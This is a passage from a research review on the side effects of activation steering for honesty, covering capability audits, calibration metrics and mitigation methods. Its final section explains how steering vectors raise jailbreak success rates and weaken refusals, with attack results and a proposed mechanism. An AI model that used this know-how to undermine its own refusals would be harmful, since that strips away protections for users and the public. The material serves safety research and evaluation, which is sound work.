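A side-effect audit compares a model's test scores before and after it is steered towards one goal, at a chosen operating point, to find what else changes. Herbster and colleagues audited honesty steering and found that some methods greatly reduced general ability, but they tested only a few abilities. An honesty vector could also make a model more biased or more flattering, which an exam like MMLU would not reveal. The broadest audits cover steering towards goals other than honesty, so their evidence about honesty steering is indirect.

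### How SteeringSafety measures unintended change

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five steering methods on three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered each model to hallucinate less, show less bias, or stop refusing harmful requests (as an attacker might). They then scored it on 18 datasets covering these behaviours as well as reasoning, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

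Three of the methods add a vector to the activations, as honesty steering usually does. The other two remove the activation's component along the chosen direction, and one of these then adds back an amount typical of examples without the behaviour. For each combination, Siu and colleagues searched over layers and, for the methods that add a vector, over strengths from −3 to 3.

In their standard setup, they discarded any setting that changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions too much. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, and set the limit at an average of 0.1. For example, if a model can continue a prompt with only two tokens and gives the first a probability of 90%, a setting that lowers this to 75% would pass, and one that lowers it to 70% would fail. They compared only the first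 token of each answer, so the filter can miss damage that builds up later.

Call a model's score on a test y before steering and y′ after it, both between 0 and 1. The benefit of steering is the average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the tests of the intended behaviour. If steering raises the share of answers without hallucinations from 60% to 70%, it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The unintended change, which Siu and colleagues call entanglement, covers the n tests of other behaviours:

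E = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ]

Suppose there are four such tests, and steering changes their scores by +2, −2, 0 and −12 percentage points. The squares are 4, 4, 0 and 144. Their average is 38, and E is the square root of that, about 6.2 points. A plain average of the changes would be −3, because the gain would cancel one of the losses. Squaring prevents that cancellation and gives the 12-point drop most of the weight.

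The formula counts improvements as side effects too, so E would be the same if the 12-point drop were a 12-point gain. Siu and colleagues therefore split the sum of squares into losses and gains. Losses make up 148 of the 152 (97%) in the example, and made up 84% across their experiments. Gains were fairly common (343, compared with 515 losses), but they were usually smaller.

A single number can also hide a serious failure. If one of 16 tests drops by 20 points and the others don't change, E is 5 points, the same as if every test had shifted by 5. A 5-point shift on every test would be tolerable in most products, but a 20-point drop on one test might mean the model has started helping criminals. A developer therefore needs the individual scores as well as E.

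### Steering against hallucination

Of the three goals, reducing hallucination is the closest to honesty, but a model that misremembers a date and states it confidently is hallucinating without lying. Siu and colleagues built their vectors from correct and incorrect answers, without instructing the model to lie. In about a fifth of the training questions for one type of hallucination, the prompt includes a passage that contradicts the model's prior knowledge, and the correct answer is the one in the passage. A vector built partly from such examples may make the model defer to its prompt, whereas an honesty vector should do nearly the opposite when an operator's prompt supplies a false story.

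Steering hardly reduced unsupported claims on Gemma or Qwen. On Llama, two methods improved accuracy by about half, but even the best settings got only about 15% of the validation questions right. Steering worked better on questions about a supplied text, and one method more than halved Gemma's errors on passages that contradict themselves. However, in the standard setup, four of the five methods made Gemma worse on average across both types of hallucination.

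The table shows the unintended changes from hallucination steering in percentage points, combined across the three models. (The losses and gains don't add up to the total because they combine as squares.)

| Area tested | Total change | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Misconceptions and distorted paraphrases | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
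| Bias | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points whichever behaviour the researchers steered. The third row is the most relevant to honesty, because it combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model changes a user's stated opinion without saying so when asked to rephrase it. The losses there were slightly larger than the gains, although less hallucination might be expected to help on both tests.

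The table omits political views because a shift in either direction is neither a gain nor a loss. Siu and colleagues measured them by asking the models to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma up to 28 points to the left and Llama up to 25 points to the right, and the shifts were largest without the KL filter. There is no obvious reason why reducing hallucination should change a model's politics, and a developer who had audited only Gemma would have predicted the wrong direction for Llama.

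Conditional steering, which was meant to limit side effects, had its worst result on Llama. The method steered the model only when a prompt's activations were similar enough to a reference vector. Llama became far more likely to agree with toxic statements about demographic groups, did worse on moral questions and refused less often.

Prompts that fail the test get the unsteered model, so the test must have switched steering on for prompts that had nothing to do with hallucination. Siu and colleagues had calibrated it to separate hallucination questions from ordinary instructions, not to exclude moral dilemmas. Similarly, the boundary in Herbster and colleagues' target-projection method classified ordinary text on Llama as dishonest. Conditional steering also ran without the KL filter, so nothing limited the damage once steering was on.

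This was an extreme case. For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective setup and added only minor side effects. But the extreme case shows that anyone who plans to steer for honesty only when needed should calibrate the trigger on a wide range of harmless prompts, then test the model with steering forced on to see what a false alarm would do.

### Comparisons with random vectors and with prompts

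*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) provides evidence that side effects depend on the direction of the steering vector, not only on the size of the disturbance. It steered three models for many behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effect on the others. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant link, so steering for one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Random directions barely changed the scores.

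The number of side effects also depended heavily on the target behaviour. On Gemma 3 4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent changed only 9. This fits the idea that side effects come from overlap between directions, as in the earlier formula α(u·v). If they came mainly from normalisation shrinking the rest of the activation, random vectors of the same length should have done about as much harm. The variation also means that an audit of one vector is a poor guide to the side effects of another, even on the same model at the same strength, so an honesty vector needs its own audit.

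It is also useful to compare steering with a prompt that asks for the same behaviour. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used 500 concepts from a catalogue of the model's internal features as targets, and a language model scored how clearly each answer expressed the target concept, from 0 to 2. They averaged eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, mathematics, bias and TruthfulQA, into one score.

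No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. One of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model but worsened the side-effect score by an average of 0.12. Most honesty vectors are computed from averages, and methods that do this generally did worse than those that learn the vector through training.

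These results may make honesty steering look worse than it is. Steering a model to bring an arbitrary concept into answers about something else almost inevitably makes them less relevant, whereas an honest answer can stay on topic. Yang and colleagues also steered both models at layer 20, which is about halfway through the larger model but more than three quarters of the way through the smaller one. They chose this layer to match earlier work on some of the learned methods, and it may not suit vectors computed from averages.

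Yang and colleagues' most useful finding for deployment is that steering can do more damage in other languages than in English. They computed the vectors from one set of data and tested them on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the plain difference of averages on the smaller model, concept expression rose by 0.31 points both in English and on average in the other four languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. With the prompt, relevance fell by 0.11 points in English and 0.20 elsewhere, and fluency hardly changed. An English-only audit of steering would have missed more than half of the damage in the other languages.

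### One letter or a whole answer

The favourable reasoning results from Siu and colleagues may not extend to longer written answers. Their reasoning tests are all multiple-choice, and the model writes a single token, the letter of its answer. Even if steering damages the model's predictions, the model still answers correctly as long as the correct letter remains the most likely. A longer answer has many more tokens at which an error can occur. If steering caused independent errors at 0.5% of tokens, it would affect 0.5% of single-letter answers but 78% of 300-token answers (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). In practice, errors can also compound, because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues.

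In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered a version of Llama-2-7B against agreeing with whatever answer the user suggests. Steering left its accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions at 38%, but lowered its score on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates written answers in conversations of several turns, from 6.63 to 6.24 out of 10. They estimate that a one-point drop can be roughly equivalent to halving the computation used for the model's original training. In the honesty experiments of Herbster and colleagues, mirror-projection steering also hurt Llama's written answers more than its MMLU score.

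Multiple-choice tests can also suggest changes that users would never see. When asked to pick a political opinion, the Llama model that Siu and colleagues tested failed to give a valid answer in 65% to 75% of cases, depending on the setup, so they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two answer letters. This method measures a leaning even when the model gives no valid answer, so a 25-point shift to the right doesn't mean that users would read right-wing answers 25% more often.

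Siu and colleagues tested written answers for some behaviours, including sycophancy, but cut the answers off after 64 tokens. That is long enough to show flattery but too short to show the gradual loss of coherence seen in ten-turn conversations. A useful audit of an always-on honesty vector would compare full-length answers from the steered and unsteered models to ordinary requests, in several languages and over many turns. Exams like MMLU are still worth running because they take little time and catch serious damage, but a good score is weak evidence that the model is fit to use.

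### Training a model to tolerate the vector

One remedy is to prepare the model for steering. The method of Stickland and colleagues, KL-then-steer, is from 2024 and used Llama-2-7B, so it is better as a proof of concept than as a guide to current models. It has three steps:

1. Compute steering vectors from contrasting examples in the usual way.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model with such vectors switched on, so that its answers to ordinary prompts match those of the original model without steering.
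3. Deploy the fine-tuned copy and steer it when needed.

The second step minimises the KL divergence between the steered copy's predictions and the original's. Stickland and colleagues varied the vector and its strength from batch to batch and left steering off for an eighth of the batches, so the model would also work normally without it. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU.

Steering still works on jailbreaks, which the vectors were meant for, even though the model has learned to cancel the vectors' effects on ordinary prompts. Stickland and colleagues explain that training used only ordinary prompts, which look very different from jailbreaks.

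That is a problem for honesty steering, because lies often occur in ordinary-looking conversations. A customer's question about a product recall looks much the same whether the answer will be true or false. If developers trained the model with the honesty vector switched on, the model might learn to ignore the vector in the conversations where it is needed.

The TruthfulQA experiment is somewhat encouraging. Each question came with a randomly chosen answer that the user claimed to favour, and the researchers steered the model against adopting it. Steering against sycophancy still worked after KL-then-steer training, even though the questions look ordinary. The training had used vectors for unrelated concepts such as crime and anger, so the model could not have learned to cancel the anti-sycophancy vector. The strengths in the table are the sizes of the multiplier.

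| Model | Strength | Chose the user's suggestion | Correct despite the suggestion | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 71% | 28% | 6.53 |
| Original | 1 | 41% | 37% | 6.45 |
| Original | 1.5 | 28% | 33% | 6.13 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 68% | 28% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 1 | 35% | 41% | 6.61 |
| KL-then-steer | 1.5 | 22% | 39% | 6.24 |

At a strength of 1, the trained model gave in to the user about half as often as it did without steering, and its written answers were practically as good. At 1.5, it gave in even less often but lost some accuracy and about 0.4 points on MT-Bench, the same drop as the original model's. So training made moderate steering safer but didn't stop strong steering from making the model perform worse. In the jailbreak experiments, the strongest setting cut the original model's MT-Bench score to 4.67, and training raised it only to 5.17.

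This wasn't a test of honesty, because the original model answered only 35% of the questions correctly when nobody suggested anything, so in many cases it probably had no correct belief to hide. The vector also came from pairs of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers, so it may have pushed the model towards the kind of answer this benchmark rewards. At a strength of 1, it raised the trained model's accuracy from 38% to 44% even when there was no suggestion to resist.

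The method also requires changing the model's weights, and part of steering's appeal is that a developer doesn't have to. It would suit a company that expects to use many steering vectors on the same model, since one round of training could make all of them less harmful.

### Protecting the model's attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, change the vector instead of the model. They studied steering inside attention heads, which decide how much each earlier token should influence the current one. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for each token it can attend to. The score of token j is

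s_j = q·k_j / √d

where q is the query, k_j is the key and d is how many numbers each contains. The head then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. Adding a steering vector r to the query with strength λ changes each score by λ(r·k_j)/√d.

Steering changes how attention is divided only if it changes some tokens' scores more than others. Each token's share of attention is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose one important token has a score of 3 and three unimportant ones have scores of 0. The important token gets 87% of the attention. If steering adds 1 to all four scores, that share stays the same, but if it adds 1 only to the unimportant tokens' scores, the share falls to 71%. The model may then overlook a number in a maths problem or a name it needs to find in a long document.

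Removing every part of the vector that shifts attention would prevent this, but Luo and colleagues found that it also removed most of the steering, because shifting attention is how this kind of steering works. Their method, SKOP, blocks only the harmful shifts:

1. Run ordinary tasks through the model and find, for each head, the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention. In contexts of about 250 tokens, it usually contained fewer than 30.
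2. Subtract the keys of the other tokens from the keys of these focus tokens, and find the main directions in which they differ.
3. Remove the parts of the steering vector that lie along those directions, but only in the heads most prone to harmful shifts.

Steering can still shift attention within the focus tokens or within the remaining tokens. SKOP kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the loss of general ability by a factor of five to seven. Even 250 examples of ordinary tasks were enough to recover much of the lost ability.

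SKOP has been tried on truthfulness, since one of the steering goals was a higher TruthfulQA score, but whether it would preserve an effect on lying is unclear. To detect that an operator's instruction conflicts with the facts, a model may need to shift its attention from one part of the prompt to another. SKOP might block that shift if the facts are not among the tokens the model normally attends to.

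The method also doesn't apply directly to the steering setup with the best honesty results so far. Herbster and colleagues add their vector to the residual stream, which changes the queries, the keys and the information that attention heads pass on, all at once. The simple formula for the change in scores then no longer holds, so finding the harmful part of the vector would require a different method.

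### Choosing the least disruptive push

A third remedy does apply to whole activations. A model may keep its abilities after a large change in one direction but lose one after a small change in another. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) observes that many steering methods implicitly treat changes in all directions as equally harmful. The paper's method, COAST, uses the normal variation in the model's activations to estimate how harmful a change in each direction would be.

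The developer chooses a steering direction and how closely the activation should line up with it. Because activations have thousands of dimensions, many activations of the same length meet that requirement, and COAST picks the one with the least estimated disruption. This is useful because ordinary steering weakens all the other information in the activation by the same proportion, while COAST can protect the parts where changes would be most disruptive.

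The paper reports a better balance between steering and general ability, but its conclusions are about steering in general, not honesty specifically. Its measure of side effects also depends on which activations count as normal. If a developer estimated it only from short English questions, COAST might protect the abilities those questions use but damage others that matter in long conversations or other languages. A developer could easily test COAST with an existing honesty vector by applying both COAST and plain addition to the same model, adjusting their strengths until they remove the same share of lies on MASK, and comparing the written answers.

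## Measurements of calibration and expressed uncertainty

Steering can leave a model's test scores unchanged but make the model worse at indicating which answers users should trust. Capability audits don't detect this because they score the answers but not the model's confidence in them.

### Scoring confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. It then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

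ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It takes each answer's confidence c, between 0 and 1, and compares it with y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives 90% confidence every time and gets 60 right. Its ECE is 30 points. If it hedges and says 70% every time, its ECE drops to 10, but users still can't tell which 60 answers to believe. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

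| Stated confidence (60 of 100 answers right) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 30 points | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 10 points | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The last two models are both perfectly calibrated, so both have an ECE of zero. Only the last one gives useful warnings, which is why it has a better Brier score.

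Researchers measure a model's confidence either by asking it for a rating or by reading the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, and the two can differ a lot. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The models were later shown their own answers and chose whether to give each one to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than token probabilities did. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction for stated confidence also changed the choice. A vector that makes a model sound less sure may therefore also make it answer less often.

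### Less bluffing, more hedging or firmer mistakes

Honesty steering could improve calibration by reducing bluffing. If a model states an invented statistic as certain while its activations show signs of doubt, an honest version would express that doubt. Its stated confidence would then drop mainly for wrong answers, so AUROC would rise along with calibration.

Uniform steering could also make the model hedge on every question, including those it can answer well, if the honest answers used to build the vector are more tentative than the dishonest ones. In an overconfident model, this would lower the ECE without making the confidence ratings more informative.

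Conversely, the model with the false belief about knuckle-cracking might drop a useful "some people say" and assert the belief outright.

These effects could begin before anyone asks the model to rate its confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in answers to trivia questions. Steering at the line break just after the answer changed the later rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the next token had no effect. The model seems to compute its confidence as it produces the answer and retrieve it later, so a steering vector applied at every token would also act on the tokens where that confidence is computed.

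Steering towards honesty may change a model's expressed confidence even if the honesty and confidence vectors are perpendicular. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The effects were also asymmetrical. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

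### When "I have no comment" counts as truthful

Declining to answer is the most extreme form of hedging, and TruthfulQA counts it as truthful. A model that answers 100 questions might get 50 right. If it instead declined 40 of the 100 at random, it would give about 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Its truthfulness would rise from 50% to about 70%, even though it would be no better at telling which answers are wrong and users would get about 20 fewer right ones. The problem would be visible in the informativeness score, which would fall to 60%.

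Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, proposed a single score that penalises such behaviour, the geometric mean of truthfulness and accuracy:

TA = √(truthfulness × accuracy)

TA falls from 50 to about 46 for the model that declines at random. If the model instead declined 35 questions it would have got wrong and 5 it would have got right, TA would rise to about 62.

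LITO tries to decline only the questions that the model would answer incorrectly. It runs Inference-Time Intervention, the attention-head method of Li and colleagues, at five strengths, because the strength that produces a correct answer varies by question. A trained classifier then predicts from the activations whether each of the five answers is correct. LITO gives the most confident answer that is predicted to be correct, or says "I have no comment" if there is none.

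On questions that people had typed into Google, LITO raised the TA score of Llama-2-Chat-7B from 29.2 to 38.8, while the best single steering strength raised it to 31.7. On TruthfulQA, LITO raised the score from 45.1 to 49.6, and the best single strength raised it to 49.9. The researchers picked the single strength with hindsight, which inflates its scores. A learned rule for declining to answer can therefore do better than steering alone, but not on every benchmark. The TA score doesn't measure calibration, since it doesn't account for how sure the model was of the answers it gave.

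### Calibration before and after truthfulness steering

Direct comparisons of calibration with and without this kind of steering are rare. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) includes one because it uses Inference-Time Intervention as a baseline. The paper tests three 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions and treats the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) in points, without and then with steering.

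| Benchmark | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek | Steered ÷ unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 8.58 → 26.01 | 4.84 → 14.67 | 6.20 → 18.80 | 3.03 for all three |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 32.88 → 12.18 | 28.51 → 10.56 | 29.48 → 10.92 | 0.37 for all three |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 20.16 → 75.94 | 5.12 → 19.29 | 13.11 → 49.39 | 3.77 for all three |

Taken at face value, the figures show that steering made calibration much worse in science and mathematics and much better on HellaSwag. But the last column is hard to believe, because three different models should not respond to steering by exactly the same factor across several benchmarks. The accuracy figures for HellaSwag and Math-MC show the same pattern, so at least some of these numbers are probably not independent measurements.

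The table's ECE of 75.94 points for steered Mistral on the mathematics questions looks wrong. The model got 27.55% of them right, so its ECE would have been only 72.45 points even if it had assigned 100% confidence to every answer. A higher figure is possible only if it assigned very high confidence to its wrong answers and low confidence to many right ones.

The comparison is therefore too doubtful to show even whether steering improves or worsens calibration. It also concerns a truthfulness vector and the probabilities of answer options, whereas chatbot users mostly see confidence expressed in words. For vectors that reduce lying, such as those tested on MASK, the effect on calibration is largely unmeasured.

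### Turning stated confidence down

The evidence on steering confidence itself is better. Steering can change a model's stated confidence very effectively, but a good expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. To find out what inflates the ratings, they took wrong answers that the model had rated highly and replaced them with the correct answers in the transcript. The rating fell sharply in many cases. They traced the difference in ratings to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers.

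In a check on Qwen2.5-3B, swapping in a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase had nearly the same effect as swapping in the correct answer, so the collapse in ratings did not come from the model recognising the truth. These components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model has said. A vector that strengthened this signal would raise confidence in false beliefs as readily as in true ones, so more confident mistakes are a realistic worry.

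Zhao and colleagues then subtracted a confidence vector from the ten most important components while the model produced its rating. On the PopQA trivia questions, the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 57.0 points to 6.3 at a strength of 0.5 and to 2.0 at 0.6. The Brier score fell from 0.495 to 0.146 at 0.5 but rose to 0.161 at 0.6. The answers were already fixed, so the higher strength most likely brought the average rating closer to the model's accuracy but made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who tuned the strength by ECE alone would have chosen 0.6, the less informative setting.

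Platt scaling, an older method that doesn't change the model's internals, had a lower ECE than the best steering setting in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues made (0.8 points against 2.0 in the PopQA case). It uses a sample of answers known to be right or wrong to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a more accurate probability. Zhao and colleagues present their steering as evidence about how overconfidence arises, not as a better calibrator, and that seems right.

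*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) helps explain why one steering strength can't suit every question. In Qwen2.5-7B, Miao and Ungar found one direction that tracks how likely the model is to answer correctly and another, almost perpendicular to it (cosine below 0.04), that tracks the confidence the model states. Steering along the second direction changes the model's stated confidence whether or not its answer is correct. On mathematics problems, it moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%.

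They therefore set the strength separately for each question. A probe estimates the model's chance of success before it answers, and the system applies the strength that normally produces a rating equal to that estimate. On the mathematics problems, ECE fell from 35.1 points to 3.3 for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

Those are excellent results, but the useful information comes from the probe, so a developer could simply display the probe's estimate next to the answer. The system also collects its ratings in a separate run, in which the model doesn't solve the problem. When Miao and Ungar steered the rating while the model was solving the problem, its accuracy fell as the steering got stronger. An always-on honesty vector that shifted confidence might also reduce accuracy, because it would be active during both solving and rating.

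### Correcting only the answers that look wrong

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a probe, but only to decide when to intervene. Each model solves a mathematics problem and then marks whether it is confident, yes or no. Qwen3-4B marks yes 97.5% of the time.

After the model has written its answer, a probe at layer 18 estimates the probability s that a confident answer would be wrong. If s is below 0.5, nothing happens. Otherwise, the method rescales the output z of each attention head in the next four layers:

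z′ = (1 + (g − 1)s) · z

Training sets a separate multiplier g for each head. A head with g = 1 is unaffected, while one with g = 0 loses 80% of its output when s = 0.8. The intervention can't make the answer worse because the answer is already complete.

ECE fell from 21.9 points to 11.7, and AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.90. The intervention changed "yes" to "no" on 82.2% of the confident wrong answers and 10.8% of the confident right ones. If a model were confident in 1,000 answers and 780 were right, the intervention would make this change on about 181 wrong answers and 84 right ones at those rates. About 95% of the remaining confident answers would be right, up from 78%. A version that acts on five earlier tokens reached an ECE of 9.2 and changed "yes" to "no" on fewer right answers (5.1%), but also on fewer wrong ones (63.3%). ECE fell less for Gemma 3 4B, from 26.3 to 16.9.

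A single steering vector, added at the same point, left Qwen3-4B's ECE at 21.9. The vector changed only 0.1% of the confident wrong answers to "no", so this result doesn't show that steering vectors can't correct overconfidence. The researchers normalised the vector and multiplied it by at most 8, so it may have been very small compared with the activations in a middle layer. The vectors used by Zhao and colleagues, and by Miao and Ungar, changed stated confidence substantially.

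The head-level method has the selectivity that honesty steering would need, but its probe was trained on thousands of math problems with known answers. The method has been tried only with a yes-or-no field, so it may not work on ordinary prose, where models express doubt with words like "probably".

### An experiment on honesty vectors

Researchers could make the missing measurement fairly easily. They could take an honesty vector that reduces lying on MASK, keep its layer and strength fixed, and run the steered model on factual questions with no incentive to lie. After each answer, they would ask for a confidence rating. The comparisons would include the unsteered model, the model with an honesty prompt, and the model steered with random vectors of the same length.

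Steering might change the model's answers, its confidence ratings or both. To separate these effects, the researchers could have the model rate each answer, steered or unsteered, once with the vector on and once with it off. If the vector changes the rating of an identical answer, it affects expressed confidence and not knowledge.

Declined questions need separate treatment. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* tells models to report zero confidence when they decline, but they don't always do so. If a model answers "I don't know" and then reports 80% confidence, the 80% may refer to the "I don't know" itself, yet the score treats it as an 80-point error. Leaving out such cases raised some calibration scores and lowered others. A steered model may also decline the hardest questions, which would make its remaining answers look better calibrated. The fairest comparison would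 use only questions that both the steered and unsteered models answered, and would also report the share declined.

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together would then show which effect dominates. If the model bluffs less, its confidence should fall mostly on wrong answers, and AUROC should rise. If it hedges on everything, its confidence should fall on right and wrong answers alike, and AUROC should stay about the same. If it states its mistakes more firmly, its confidence on wrong answers should rise. The data would also show whether a Platt curve fitted to the unsteered model still works with steering on. If it doesn't, a company that shows its users calibrated probabilities would have to refit the curve every time it changed the steering strength.

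## Tests of refusals and resistance to jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as help with counterfeiting money. Steering with an honesty vector v could accidentally interfere with these refusals. Refusal has its own direction r in the activations, and by the overlap formula, steering with v moves the activations along r by α(r·v). If this number is negative, the model becomes easier to talk into harmful answers, and if it is positive, the model refuses more requests, including some harmless ones.

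It is hard to predict whether an honesty vector would make a model refuse harmful requests more or less often. The honest answers used to build the vector disclose something that the dishonest ones withhold, so it may partly encode telling users what they ask for, which could reduce refusals. When Casademunt and colleagues steered Qwen3-VL-8B for honesty, its refusals on censored political topics fell by almost half. But honesty vectors also seem to weaken the effect of malicious instructions, which most jailbreaks contain, so they could make jailbreaks less effective. Most of the experiments below steered for something other than honesty, so they show how large the risk from steering can be, but not how large it is for honesty vectors.

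### A vector meant to make the product better

*Steering Externalities*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers a developer who adds a steering vector to improve a product and an attacker who sees only the model's answers and doesn't need to know that it is steered. The latest version of the paper covers vectors for truthfulness, reasoning, structured output and fewer refusals of harmless requests, and reports that such vectors erode safety, with attack success rates rising to over 80% on standard benchmarks. That figure describes the experiments as a whole and isn't an estimate for truthfulness steering. Truthfulness is the closest of these goals to honesty, though, so its inclusion is a bad sign for honesty steering.

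The detailed figures are for two other vectors. The compliance vector came from 100 harmless questions, each paired with a helpful answer and a refusal. The JSON vector came from 400 requests, with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and the first Gemma 7B, all released in 2023 or early 2024.

Even without a jailbreak, compliance steering raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised it on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. The next table shows the results for Llama-2-7B under CoP, PAIR and TAP, three automated attacks that search for prompts that get past the model's refusals.

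| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Harmful requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The PAIR and TAP results are weak evidence, because with 50 requests a rise from 10% to 14% means two more harmful answers. The CoP results are more reliable.

As expected, the compliance vector weakens refusals, since its training pairs contrast answers with refusals. The JSON vector's effect is more worrying because its pairs differ only in a formatting instruction, but this effect may not come from any special overlap with refusal. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that steering in a random direction can raise the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and the 11.5-point rise from JSON steering without a jailbreak is within that range. The comparison is rough because the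 models and steering strengths differ, but it suggests that strong enough steering can weaken refusals whatever behavior the vector targets.

A check of ordinary answer quality would not have caught the problem, because all three models scored slightly higher on everyday requests after compliance steering. Refusals are also hard to measure. On the same benchmark of harmful requests, the unsteered Llama-3-8B had a refusal rate of 25% according to one automatic judge and 86% according to another. With compliance steering, the rates fell to 11% and 30% respectively, so the finding that refusals decreased is more reliable than any of the individual rates.

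### How a small push becomes a harmful answer

The first of the two parts of the proposed mechanism is that steering can change how an answer begins. A model's safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of its answer. An answer that starts with "I'm sorry" tends to continue as a refusal, while one that starts with "Sure, here is" tends to comply. If steering lowered the probability of a refusing start from 98% to 60% on harmful requests, 40% of the answers would start without a refusal and tend to continue that way, even if steering barely changed any later token.

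The measurements fit this account. The steered and unsteered models' token-by-token predictions differed most in the first few tokens of the answer, especially for harmful requests, and the gap then quickly levelled off.

Leaving the opening of each answer unsteered might fix this. With honesty steering, that may not be enough, because the vector would still act on the prompt, which determines how the answer begins. Leaving the prompt unsteered as well would make the steering much less effective, since Herbster and colleagues found that most of the honesty gain disappeared when they steered only the answer.

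The second part of the mechanism is that steering makes the model's internal representations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones. In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe can distinguish the two kinds of request at every layer. Suppose the model refuses whenever a harmfulness score w·h is above zero. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the score by α(w·v). If w·v = −0.8, a request that scores 1.5 without steering drops to 0.7 at α = 1, and the model still refuses it. At α = 2, the score drops to −0.1, and the model treats the request as harmless.

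The evidence for this part is weaker. In a t-SNE plot of Llama-3-8B's activations at layer 30, about 61% of the harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under compliance steering and 58% under JSON steering. But t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces thousands of dimensions to two. The percentages also don't predict behaviour. They are nearly equal, but by the second judge's count, compliance steering cut this model's refusals from 86% to 30% and JSON steering only to 83%.

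### Nine behaviours and the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured the overlap with refusal directly in a March 2026 safety audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models towards and away from nine behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination, openness, a survival instinct, coordination with other AIs, opposition to LGBTQ rights and "self-awareness". Honesty was not one of the nine. The models were Llama-2-7B, the first Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the newest of them date from September 2024.

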